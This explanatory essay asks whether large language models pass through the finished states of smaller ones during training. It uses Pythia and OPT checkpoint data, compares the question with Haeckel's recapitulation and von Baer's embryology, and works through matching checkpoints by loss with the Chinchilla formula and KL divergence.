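# Do larger language models pass through the finished states of smaller ones?

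## What is claimed about small and large models?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train it by starting with random numbers and correcting them step by step against real text, which makes its predictions far better. They also build models in several sizes, and the large ones usually end up predicting better than the small ones. Some researchers think that more training and more size have much the same effect, so that a large model partway through its training behaves like a smaller model that has finished training.

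The idea that larger language models pass through the finished states of smaller ones resembles recapitulation, the nineteenth-century zoologist Ernst Haeckel's doctrine that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. Biologists have since abandoned that doctrine, but the resemblance is not evidence for or against the claim about language models. Whether that claim is true depends largely on which version of it someone means.

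The clearest early statement of the claim is in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), which studied Meta's OPT models and concluded that "large models first replicate small models' behavior on the same subset of tokens". People usually trace the claim to Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. However, the case studies in the Pythia paper concern gender bias, memorisation and the effect of word frequency, and none of them tests the claim.

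### Training, loss and checkpoints

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a huge body of text by giving every token in the vocabulary a probability. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Each adjustment is called a step and is based on a large batch of text.

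Loss measures how badly a model predicts. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average surprise over all tokens, in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. The loss is then 2.30 nats and the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each position. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000, which is roughly where training begins.

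Now take a second model that gives each of the three true tokens a probability of 0.1. Its loss is also 2.30 and its perplexity 10, but the two models assign the same probability to only one of the three tokens, so models with equal loss can make quite different predictions.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment of training, which can be loaded and run as a working model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every model is a snapshot of a process, and that researchers have focused too much on the last snapshot.

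### The Pythia suite

A scaling suite is a family of models of different sizes, trained in the same way on the same data, with publicly released checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It has sixteen models, because each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicates. For each version of the Pile, all eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or about 300 billion tokens in total.

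The developers saved 154 checkpoints per model. Of these, 144 are evenly spaced, saved before the first step and after every thousandth step. The other ten, saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, cover the very start of training. The table gives some of the paper's figures for the version trained on the full Pile. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

| Model | Parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | Layers | Peak learning rate | LAMBADA accuracy at the last checkpoint |
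|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 0.0010 | 18.5% |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 0.0006 | 32.8% |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 0.0003 | 51.6% |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 0.0003 | 56.2% |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 0.0002 | 61.6% |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 0.00016 | 64.7% |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 0.00012 | 67.3% |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 0.00012 | 70.5% |

The models differ in more than size. Larger models have lower learning rates, which set the size of each correction, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that the 1B model is also the only one EleutherAI trained in a different number format, after a spike in its loss late in the run. Some of the published files are also faulty. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the 2.8B files for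 steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the model stopped changing early in its run.

The original suite has one run per size, so it cannot show how much of a difference between two models is due to luck. Biderman and Schoelkopf's team estimated that 25 runs per size would have cost about 10 million dollars. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later partly addressed this by adding nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each added run has its own random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

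The public record of OPT's training is less complete. Meta AI released the family in 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but the training data and most of the checkpoints are not public. Xia's team got between 18 and 36 checkpoints for each of six sizes from OPT's developers. All the sizes trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique, but with different batch sizes. The 125M model took 600,000 steps of half a million tokens, and the 13B model took 75,000 steps of four million. Two OPT models at the same step may therefore have trained on different amounts of text.

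OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open family, is newer and has long runs with many checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that OLMo 2 differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimiser and schedule, so a researcher cannot treat an OLMo 2 model as another size of Pythia. It is also harder to say when an OLMo model is finished than when a Pythia model is, because a Pythia run has only one stage and one end. The checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) divides OLMo 3's training into three stages, of about 1.4 million, 48,000 and 12,000 steps. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes an Allen Institute model whose developers ran the second stage three times, producing three models.

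The public evidence on this question comes from models far below the 2026 frontier. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models develop in training, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that companies rarely give outsiders access to intermediate checkpoints, even when they allow some access to a model's internals.

### A grid of size against training time

A scaling suite can be pictured as a grid, with one row for each model size and one column for each training checkpoint. One version of Pythia has 8 sizes and 154 checkpoints of each, or 1,232 models in total. Each row shows how one model changes during training, and the last column shows how finished models differ with size. Most research on scale has used only the finished models.

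The claim compares the last checkpoint of a smaller model in the suite with an intermediate checkpoint of a larger one, so the two differ in both size and training step. A finished 160M model has trained on 300 billion tokens, while the 12B checkpoint that matches it, if there is one, may have trained on a small fraction of that. Choosing the checkpoint is a separate problem, and comparing models at the same step doesn't solve it. Two Pythia models at the same step have trained on the same text, but they have different losses and have used very different amounts of computing. The full 12B run took 72,300 GPU-hours and the full 70M run took 510.

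A checkpoint from the middle of a training run also differs in kind from the finished model. In Pythia the learning rate falls during training to a tenth of its peak, so an unfinished model has not had time to settle. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models that had completed runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints from the same points of a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning, and *EvoLM* attributes the gap to the missing learning-rate decay and data repetition. An unfinished large model may therefore differ from a finished small one simply because it is unfinished.

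### Four versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that some checkpoint of the large model gets the same benchmark score as the finished small model. This is almost certain to be true. An untrained 12B model scores close to zero on LAMBADA and the finished one scores 70.5%, so at some point in training its accuracy must pass the finished 160M model's 32.8%, though it could skip that exact figure between two checkpoints. A match means even less on a test that neither model can do. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the finished 70M model scores 21.0% and the finished 12B model scores 22.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

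During training, a large model can match a small model's final score without having learned the same things. Suppose a test has 100 questions on grammar and 100 on facts. The small model learns grammar first and finishes with 90 grammar questions and 30 factual questions right, for a score of 120. The large model learns facts first, and at some checkpoint it gets 40 grammar questions and 80 factual questions right, which is also 120.

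Shared order is the claim that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same sequence. Researchers defend some form of it in several recent studies, including *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests it across OLMo, Pythia and other families. But a larger model L can learn in the same order as a smaller model S without ever passing through S's final state. Suppose S finishes with a grammar score of 90 and 30 facts, and L also learns grammar first, but faster. L has 10 facts when its grammar score reaches 90, and its grammar score is 97 by the time it has 30 facts. In between, it has a grammar score of 95 and 25 facts, which matches S's total of 120, but no checkpoint of L has S's final mix of 90 and 30.

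The strong claim, the endpoint match, is that some checkpoint of the large model gives nearly the same output as the finished small model on each input. This is the version that resembles Haeckel's doctrine, because it concerns a finished form. L could reach the right mix, 90 and 30, and still not match S, because its 30 facts might not be the ones S had learned, and the two models might give very different probabilities to answers they both got right. But the endpoint match is narrower than shared order in one respect. It concerns only one pair of cells in the grid, so L could reach S's final state by a different route.

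The same problem arises with real data. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained with less compute could predict which training passages the finished 12B Pythia would memorise. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 32 tokens of it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Of the passages that the finished 12B model had memorised, the finished 1B model had memorised 51.2%. The 12B model's own checkpoint about a sixth of the way through training had memorised 50.0%, counting only the first 23 million sequences of the data. Each figure measures overlap with the finished 12B model, so the 1B model and the 12B checkpoint could have similar percentages even if the passages they memorised were almost entirely different.

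How similar two models must be to count as "nearly the same" depends partly on how much training runs vary by chance. Van der Wal's team compared the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. At the end of training, the models' agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It would be unreasonable to expect an unfinished large model to agree with a finished small one more closely than two runs of the small one agree with each other.

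In its most demanding version, the claim is also that the two models produce their outputs by the same internal mechanism. Suppose that S and L both give sensible continuations after "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". S uses a component that looks one word back, while L uses one that finds the noun's adjective wherever it is in the sentence. The adjective usually comes right before the noun in English, so the outputs can agree on almost all ordinary text, but they differ when an experimenter moves the adjective away from that position.

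Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, reports something close to this in the Pythia models. He and a colleague studied attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens when a model processes a later one, and identified those that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. When they varied the position or part of speech of that second word, the heads in the smaller models were more easily disrupted than those in the larger models. Trott suggests that the small models' heads may do something as simple as attending to the previous word.

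Tigges and colleagues (2024) found evidence that points the other way, at least at a coarser level of description. Pythia models had broadly the same high-level mechanisms across sizes and checkpoints, and several of these mechanisms appeared after 2 to 10 billion tokens regardless of model size. This is good evidence that models of different sizes share mechanisms, but weaker evidence that a large model passes through a small one's final state, because at 10 billion tokens the small model still has 97% of its training left.

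## What did Haeckel and von Baer say, and why was recapitulation abandoned?

Two animals can look alike early in development without either passing through the other's adult form. Nineteenth-century embryologists argued for decades over whether vertebrate embryos merely resemble one another or repeat the adult forms of simpler animals. Similarly, language models of different sizes could learn things in the same order without the larger ones passing through the finished states of the smaller ones.

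### A ladder or a branching path

Recapitulation is older than Darwin's theory of evolution. The German anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel proposed a version of it in 1808, and Étienne Serres, in France, stated it formally between 1824 and 1826, which is why historians call it the Meckel-Serres law. In this view, animals form a single scale from simple to complex, and the embryo of a higher animal takes the adult form of each lower animal in turn. A human embryo would be a microscopic water creature while it was a simple vesicle, a mussel once it had a liver, and a fish once it had bones. The lower animals had to be simpler than the higher ones, but didn't have to be their ancestors.

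Karl Ernst von Baer, then at the University of Königsberg, published his reply in 1828. He had compared the embryos of several vertebrates and found features that did not fit a ladder. Birds have a yolk sac, for example, and frogs do not, although frogs should have one if a bird embryo takes its structures from the animals below it. Von Baer proposed four rules instead:

1. The general features of a large group of animals appear in the embryo before the special ones. A chick has the beginnings of a backbone, as every vertebrate does, before it has feathers.
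2. Less general features develop out of more general ones, until the most special appear. A bud becomes a limb, and the limb becomes a wing.
3. An embryo does not pass through the forms of other animals, but grows steadily more different from them.
4. The embryo of a higher animal never resembles the adult of a lower animal, only its embryo.

The third and fourth rules contradict Meckel and Serres. In von Baer's account, fish and human embryos start out alike and then diverge, and neither passes through the other's adult form. His rules describe this pattern but don't give an evolutionary reason for it, which Darwin later supplied. Related species inherit similar embryos from a common ancestor, and many of the differences between them arise late in development, so their embryos remain similar even after the adults have diverged. Darwin saw no reason to think that an embryo at any stage looks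 like an adult ancestor.

The word "general" in the rules is vague. Richardson and Keuck (2002), in *Haeckel's ABC of evolution and development*, point out that a "general" feature could be an ancient one or simply a common one. A feature can be common in a group without being old.

### Haeckel's biogenetic law

Ernst Haeckel, professor of zoology at Jena, revived recapitulation in 1866 and gave it an evolutionary form. He used "ontogeny" for the development of an individual and "phylogeny" for the history of its ancestors, and his biogenetic law held that ontogeny is a short, fast repetition of phylogeny. In this version, the rungs of Meckel's ladder were ancestors. *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* notes that Haeckel used "phylogeny" only for a series of forms, not for his branching family trees. He knew that the history of a whole group branches, but his law applied only to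 the direct line of descent leading to a single species.

For an embryo to repeat its ancestors' adult forms, new stages must appear at the end of development, after the old adult form, and the earlier stages must take less time. *Freudarwin*, an article on Freud's debt to evolutionary theory, describes how Haeckel connected these two processes. He thought that an adult acquires a new characteristic, its descendants inherit it as the last step of their development, and the whole sequence speeds up so that growing up takes no longer than before.

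Suppose an ancestor develops through stages A, B, C and D, spending five days on each, and D is the adult form. A descendant then adds stage E. At five days a stage, its development would take 25 days instead of 20, and a lineage that kept adding stages would eventually take far too long to mature. If each stage shortens to four days, the descendant again finishes in 20 days, and its embryo completes stage D, the ancestor's adult form, by day 16. If the new feature had instead replaced D or been inserted between B and C, the descendant would not pass through the ancestor's adult form.

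Haeckel thought that embryos kept an imperfect record of their ancestry. He compared an animal's ancestors to the alphabet, and said that its embryo might show only A, B, F, H, I, K and L. Embryos also adapt to their own conditions of life, so an ancestral form could be altered, which he compared to a Greek letter replacing a Latin one. But he was inconsistent about how much of the record survived. Richardson and Keuck found that, on the same page of one book, he claimed "complete parallelism" between evolution and development and called the embryo's summary "very incomplete". It is also not always clear whether he thought that embryos repeat whole ancestral stages or only single features.

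### One observation, two readings

About four weeks after conception, a human embryo has a row of bulges, called pharyngeal arches, on each side of what will be its neck, with grooves between them. Fish embryos have these arches too, and in fish they develop into the structures that support the gills.

On a Haeckelian reading, the grooves in the human embryo are the gill slits of an adult fish-like ancestor, which evolution has pushed back to an early stage of development. Stephen Jay Gould described Haeckel's view this way in his 1977 book *Ontogeny and Phylogeny*. Under von Baer's rules, the arches between these grooves belong to vertebrate embryos in general and develop differently in each kind of animal, into gills in fish and parts of the jaw and ear in mammals.

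The two readings differ over what else the human embryo should have. A working gill has lamellae, thin plates that take oxygen from the water. If the embryo were repeating an adult fish, we would expect at least a trace of them, but there is none. Haeckel himself acknowledged this, writing in passages that Richardson and Keuck quote that the embryos of reptiles, birds and mammals never have lamellae and never breathe through gills. The human embryo therefore shares the unfinished structure with the fish rather than a working gill, as von Baer's fourth rule says.

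The adult fish has also changed from the common starting point. It goes through a long development of its own and ends up with features that no human embryo ever had, so it is not simply an animal that stopped at an early stage.

### Why biologists gave up the law

Recapitulation was abandoned partly because it had so many exceptions. The embryologist Francis Balfour, in *A Comparison of the Early Stages in the Development of Vertebrates*, saw no reason in principle why natural selection should act only on adults. If it also acts on embryos, early stages can change or disappear, and what remains is an unreliable guide to ancestry. The order in which organs form can change too. Haeckel himself thought that the human heart, brain and eyes formed earlier in the embryo, relative to other organs, than they had in evolution, and that the gut tube and genital organs formed later.

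Critics sometimes attacked a stricter law than Haeckel's. One argument was that bird embryos should grow scales before feathers, because birds descend from reptiles, but don't. Richardson and Keuck reply that Haeckel allowed one form to replace another. That defence is fair, but such exceptions make the law much less useful. If stages can be missing, altered or out of order, almost no embryo could count as evidence against the law, and a biologist can't tell from the embryo alone which of its features are ancestral.

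Other animals show the reverse of the law. Most salamanders lose their feathery external gills when they mature and leave the water. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, keeps its gills, stays in the water and breeds there. Its adult form resembles the young of its ancestors. Evolution has in effect removed the last part of development, so the axolotl does not normally pass through its ancestors' adult form.

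Genetics then removed the reason to expect new stages to be added at the end of development. According to UC Berkeley's teaching site on evolution, mutations in individual genes can add or remove a stage at any point in development, and can speed development up or slow it down. Richardson and Keuck raise two more problems. First, an adult organ is large, complex and made of specialised cells, while an organ's first rudiment in the embryo is small, simple and made of cells that have not yet specialised, so a change of timing alone could hardly turn one into the other. Second, even a feature that appears last depends on earlier changes in how genes and cells behave, so evolution can't simply attach it to the end of an otherwise unchanged sequence.

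### The embryo drawings

Haeckel's drawings damaged his reputation more than any of this. In 1868 he printed one woodcut three times, as the embryo of a dog, a chicken and a turtle. The zoologist Ludwig Rütimeyer noticed the same year, and Haeckel later admitted to "an imprudent folly", which he blamed on lack of time. His best-known plate, from 1874, shows eight species, from fish to human, in columns and three stages of development in rows. The embryos in the top row are almost identical.

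Over a century later, Richardson, Hanken and colleagues (1997), in *There Is No Highly Conserved Embryonic Stage in the Vertebrates*, examined real embryos from a wide range of vertebrate groups at the tailbud stage, when the tail has begun to form. Biologists had thought that vertebrates were most alike at about this stage. The embryos varied more than tenfold in greatest length, and also differed in their proportions, in when their organs developed and in their number of body segments. The team concluded that Haeckel had drawn a stylised embryo of a reptile, bird or mammal rather than a stage that all vertebrates share.

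Richardson and Keuck looked for the drawings Haeckel had copied and found that many of his later stages were entirely accurate, but that the earliest were often less so. He had removed the limb buds from several embryos, and his youngest fish and salamander both look like copies of a single fish that another embryologist had drawn in 1833. These changes made the embryos look more alike at the earliest stage, where his argument most needed them to be similar.

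However, Haeckel's drawings are weaker evidence about recapitulation than their fame suggests. The most striking resemblance they show is between embryos, which is what von Baer's rules predict. An accurate plate could show that embryos are less alike than Haeckel claimed, but even a perfect match across the top row would not show that any embryo passes through an ancestor's adult form.

### His and the question of causes

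Wilhelm His, a Swiss anatomist and one of Haeckel's fiercest critics, objected on different grounds. *The revolutionary developmental biology of Wilhelm His, Sr* (Richardson and Keuck, 2022) describes his theory that an embryo takes shape through unequal growth. In this theory, the early embryo is a thin elastic sheet, and some parts of it grow faster than others. The growing tissue pushes against its surroundings and the sheet folds, dividing into regions that later form different parts of the body.

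Wilhelm His tested the idea with simple materials. When he fixed a strip of leather along one edge and forced it into a curve, it buckled into a row of folds like the grooves between an embryo's body segments. Rubber tubes that he slit and bent took on shapes much like those of the early brain. He similarly explained the chick's beak by saying that the eyes grow so large that they squeeze the tissue between them into a narrow, protruding shape.

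If forces inside the embryo are enough to fold it, the adult form of a distant ancestor isn't needed to explain the folding. Gould thought this objection was more fundamental than any complaint about particular embryos, because it made the biogenetic law irrelevant even where the parallel was real. A biologist could accept that an embryo's stages match the order of its ancestors and still deny that the ancestors' order produced them.

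His's models show that mechanical forces could produce these shapes, but not that they do. He also held that each species has its own pattern of growth and that these patterns change in evolution. Mechanics may therefore explain how a mammal's arches form, but his argument leaves out why a mammal inherits a pattern of growth that produces arches, which only ancestry explains. Haeckel's mistake was to use ancestry to explain both how the arches form and why the growth pattern is inherited.

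Wilhelm His also measured embryos, at a time when most people relied on overall impressions. He traced the outlines of embryos from six species, cut out the parts and weighed the paper, and found that each species had its own proportions. But his embryos were mostly older than the nearly identical ones in Haeckel's top row, so his measurements could not show whether the younger embryos were alike.

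### What survives

The development of a single feature sometimes follows the order of its evolution. Richardson and Keuck list nineteen studies with possible evidence for this, on subjects including spores, teeth and the hind limbs of whales. Whole groups of features recapitulated together in only one of these studies, on bivalve molluscs. Richardson and Keuck conclude that the biogenetic law is supported only for single features, which leaves little evidence for the claim that an embryo passes through an entire adult form.

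Biologists have also kept the idea of heterochrony, an evolutionary change in the timing or rate of development. Haeckel introduced the term for changes in the order in which organs appear. Gould's 1977 book applied it more to growth and shape, which biologists can measure on a continuous scale. Recapitulation is then one of several possible results. If development speeds up and then goes further than it did in the ancestor, a descendant can pass through something like the ancestor's adult form. If development slows down or stops early, the adult descendant looks like a young ancestor, as the axolotl does. Different parts of the same animal can shift in different directions.

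Von Baer's first and third rules imply a funnel, with embryos most alike at the beginning and less alike from then on. Many biologists now favour an hourglass, in which related species differ early, become more alike in the middle of embryonic development and then diverge again. Wilhelm His had described this pattern in 1875, although he did not call it an hourglass, and Denis Duboule and Rudolf Raff developed the modern version in the 1990s. Raff suggested that the parts of the embryo depend on one another most in the middle of development, so a change to any of them at that stage is especially likely to do harm.

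In 2010 an issue of *Nature* carried two studies that looked for the hourglass in gene activity. One of them, *Gene expression divergence recapitulates the developmental hourglass model* (Kalinka, Varga and colleagues, 2010), compared six species of fruit fly. The researchers expected gene activity to vary between species as anatomy does, more in early and late development than in the middle (The Panda's Thumb, *It's just a stage. A phylotypic stage. Part II*, 2010).

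Kalinka and colleagues followed each gene's activity through development in six species and asked which model of evolution best fitted the differences between them. At every time point, more than 80% of genes fitted best with models that included stabilising selection, in which natural selection works against departures from a favoured level of activity. Among the genes whose favoured level was the same in all six species, this constraint was strongest in mid-embryo. Selection therefore constrained most genes throughout development, and the hourglass reflects changes in the strength of that constraint.

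Tomislav Domazet-Lošo and Diethard Tautz took another approach in their study of zebrafish, which The Panda's Thumb's *It's just a stage. A phylotypic stage. Part III* (2010) describes as the companion to the fruit-fly paper. They gave each gene a rank for its evolutionary age, with low numbers for ancient genes and high numbers for recent ones. They then averaged the ranks at each stage of development, giving more weight to the more active genes. For genes with age ranks r and activity levels e, the result is the transcriptome age index:

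index = (r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + …) / (e₁ + e₂ + …)

Suppose there are only two genes, an older one with rank 1 and a younger one with rank 10. If the older gene has an activity of 80 and the younger one 20, the index is (80 + 200) / 100, or 2.8. If each has an activity of 50, the index is 5.5. A lower index means that older genes account for more of the activity. In zebrafish, the index was lowest in mid-embryo. This fits the hourglass, but less directly than the fruit-fly result, because the index measures the age of the genes in use and doesn't compare embryos of different species.

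Later studies have found similar patterns in plants, fungi and brown algae. In *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis*, Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) compared gene activity in mice and zebrafish and found that it was most similar at the neurula stage, when the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord forms. Every cell type they could match between the two species showed the same peak in similarity.

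The hourglass is still disputed. Richardson, Allen and colleagues (1998), in *Somite number and vertebrate evolution*, found that vertebrates already differ in their number of body segments at the supposedly similar tailbud stage, and that these differences foreshadow the number of vertebrae in the adult. Damatac's team acknowledge that some later comparisons of anatomy found no hourglass and that most studies cover few species. A comparison of ten major animal groups found that gene activity differed most in the middle of development, the reverse of an hourglass, although critics objected that it used only one species from each group. The evidence for a similar middle stage is good within some groups, particularly vertebrates, but much weaker for animals as a whole.

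Where the hourglass holds, it counts against von Baer's claim that embryos are most alike at the very start. For example, the whole of a mouse egg divides into cells but only part of a zebrafish egg does, and the two embryos become more alike afterwards. Kalinka and Tomancak (2012) argue from several kinds of evidence that early animal embryos are not highly conserved. *The Hourglass and the Early Conservation Models* describes the hourglass and the funnel as co-existing in vertebrates. Neither pattern supports Haeckel, because both compare embryos with embryos rather than with adults, and both are consistent with von Baer's rule that no embryo passes through another animal's adult form.

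### Four predictions for language models

Each Pythia model starts training from its own random weights, so the finished 160M model is not an ancestor of the 12B model. A Haeckelian claim about language models is therefore closer to Meckel's ladder, on which the lower forms only had to be simpler. But the biological accounts still lead to different predictions for a scaling suite.

Haeckel's account predicts that a large model passes through a small model's finished state, including whatever the small model learned at the end of training, and then goes further. The large model should also reach that state early, because recapitulation compresses the older stages.

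On von Baer's account, the small and large models start alike, learn general things first and then diverge. The small model's late features should therefore be missing from every checkpoint of the large one. For example, a small model with little room for facts might end up answering most questions about dates with a few common years, while a large model that learns the actual dates may never adopt that habit. Even when the large model is most similar to the small one, it should resemble an unfinished small model more than a finished one. An hourglass pattern would change only the beginning of this account, by allowing the models to differ at first and become more alike before they diverge.

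Under truncated development, the axolotl's pattern, the small model would be a large one that stopped early. The finished small model would then match an earlier state of the large one, as it would under Haeckel's account, so we can't distinguish the two accounts by a match alone, but we might by timing. Suppose the 12B model at step 20,000 behaves like the finished 160M model. If truncation alone explains this, both models went through the same changes at about the same steps, and the small one changed little in its remaining 123,000 steps. If Haeckel's pattern holds, the small model was still developing late in its run, and the large one went through the same changes much faster.

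The fourth prediction comes from a weaker form of recapitulation that the psychologist Jean Piaget favoured. He thought that individual development and evolutionary history run in parallel because similar outside constraints act on both. For language models, the obvious constraint is the training text. If the text sets the order in which models learn, changing the text should change that order in small and large models alike. For instance, making chemistry facts ten times more common should lead both to learn those facts earlier. If the order comes from the models' design instead, it should stay much the same. This prediction concerns why small and large models might share an order, not whether larger models pass through the finished states of smaller ones.

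## How can a finished small model be compared fairly with an unfinished large one?

To test any of these predictions, a researcher must choose a checkpoint of the large model to compare with the finished small one. Pythia provides 154 to choose from, and the choice can make the same two models look alike or quite different. The obvious options are to match the models by amount of training text, training compute, loss or score on a task.

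### Four ways to match

Matching by tokens is easy in Pythia, but it pairs the finished 410M model with the finished 12B model, because both were trained on the same amount of text. If the 12B model passed through the 410M model's final state, it did so much earlier, and this comparison will miss it. Matching by tokens works better for testing whether models learn something after the same amount of text, whatever their size, as Tigges and colleagues did for several mechanisms.

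To match models by compute, we can use the approximation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) that training takes 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The full 410M run then takes about 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The 12B model has used that many after 10.25 billion tokens, at about step 4,900. Matching by compute is sensible for someone with a fixed compute budget, but two models trained with the same compute needn't be equally good.

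A matched-loss comparison uses the checkpoint where the large model's loss on held-out text equals the finished small model's. This is the most useful rule for the endpoint match, because two models that give nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same loss. But models with equal loss can still differ in other ways, such as how well they transfer to new tasks.

Task scores are less reliable because they can go down as well as up. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured how well the answer scores of several Pythia models tracked the correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 12B model scored 0.632 at step 4,000, 0.561 at step 8,000 and 0.662 at step 16,000. A small model that finished at 0.6 would therefore match it at three or more points in training. Small models' scores can fall too. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy dropped between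 about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they tested below 410M. Studies that date a skill by the step at which accuracy crosses a threshold have the same problem.

### A worked example

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model that the team trained to test their conclusions:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

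The first term is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second, the capacity limit, is the loss from having too few parameters, which remains however long the model trains. The third is the loss from limited training.

For a 410M model and 300 billion tokens, N^0.34 is about 848 and D^0.28 is about 1,635. The second term is then 0.48 and the third is 0.25, which gives a loss of 2.42. For a 12B model, the second term is 0.15, so the total loss is the same when the third term is 0.58. That happens when D^0.28 is about 710, or D is about 15.3 billion tokens. In Pythia that would be around step 7,300, or 5% of the way through training.

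The two models have the same loss for different reasons. About two-thirds of the small model's excess loss over the ideal comes from its size, and further training can't remove it. Almost four-fifths of the large model's excess comes from its short training. This suggests that their predictions may differ, but the formula can't confirm it because it gives only total loss, not which tokens each model gets wrong.

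The published constants were also inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original paper had rounded the exponent on D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team also confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The table shows the example calculated with each set of constants.

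| Constants | Finished 410M model: loss from size + from limited training | Its total loss | Tokens for the 12B model to match | 12B model: loss from size + from limited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.48 + 0.25 | 2.42 | 15.3 billion | 0.15 + 0.58 |
| Published, before rounding | 0.49 + 0.22 | 2.40 | 12.0 billion | 0.15 + 0.55 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.49 + 0.13 | 2.44 | 9.4 billion | 0.15 + 0.47 |

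In every row, the large model's loss still comes mainly from short training, but the matching point moves by more than a third. The correction also changes which model is ahead at equal compute. With the published constants, the 12B model has a loss of 2.49 after 10.25 billion tokens, which is worse than the small model's 2.42. With the refitted constants, its loss is 2.42, slightly better than the small model's 2.44.

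These figures are predictions from a formula fitted to different models trained on different text, not measurements of Pythia. The formula is also less reliable for runs like these. Hoffmann's team report larger errors for runs of up to 10²¹ operations, which is about the size of both runs here. Besiroglu's team found that the formula fitted badly when a model had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and the 12B model has only about one at its matching point. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs grew. A researcher should therefore measure the loss of real checkpoints and use the formula only to choose which ones to measure first.

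### The learning rate

A more specific problem here is that the formula describes completed runs. It applies to a 12B model whose training was planned to end at 15.3 billion tokens, but the real Pythia checkpoint comes from a run planned for 300 billion.

The difference in learning rate matters because a high rate early in a run helps a model improve quickly but keeps its weights from settling. By the end of training, the 410M model's rate has fallen from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve that falls slowly at first, so at step 7,300 the 12B model's rate is still above 99% of its 0.00012 peak, about four times the 410M model's final rate.

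When comparing their results with earlier work, Hoffmann's team noted that a model's loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to stop there. They trained each model size on four schedules of different lengths and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. The best run was always in the last 15% of its schedule.

The real 12B model will therefore probably reach the small model's loss later than the formula predicts. By then it will have trained on more text than a settled model with the same loss, and some of its errors will come from unsettled weights. The two models' predictions might then differ because of the learning rate rather than size, and any resemblance might disappear once the large model's weights settle.

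The best way to make the comparison fair is to train another large model on a learning-rate schedule that ends at the matching point. It takes less compute to continue training from a checkpoint shortly before that point, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, and compare the result with the small model. Both methods require training beyond the released checkpoints.

### Comparing predictions one at a time

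Once we have a pair of models with equal loss, we need to compare what they predict for each input. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If S(v) and L(v) are the probabilities that the small and large models give to token v, then at each position in the text

KL(S‖L) = Σ S(v) × ln[S(v)/L(v)]

where the sum is over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise.

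Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the next word is "Canberra". The small model gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. The large model gives Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.1 and Melbourne 0.3, and their probabilities for all other words match. Both models have a surprisal of 0.69 nats on the true word, and both rank Canberra first. But the KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/3), or 0.22 nats, because their probabilities for the wrong answers differ.

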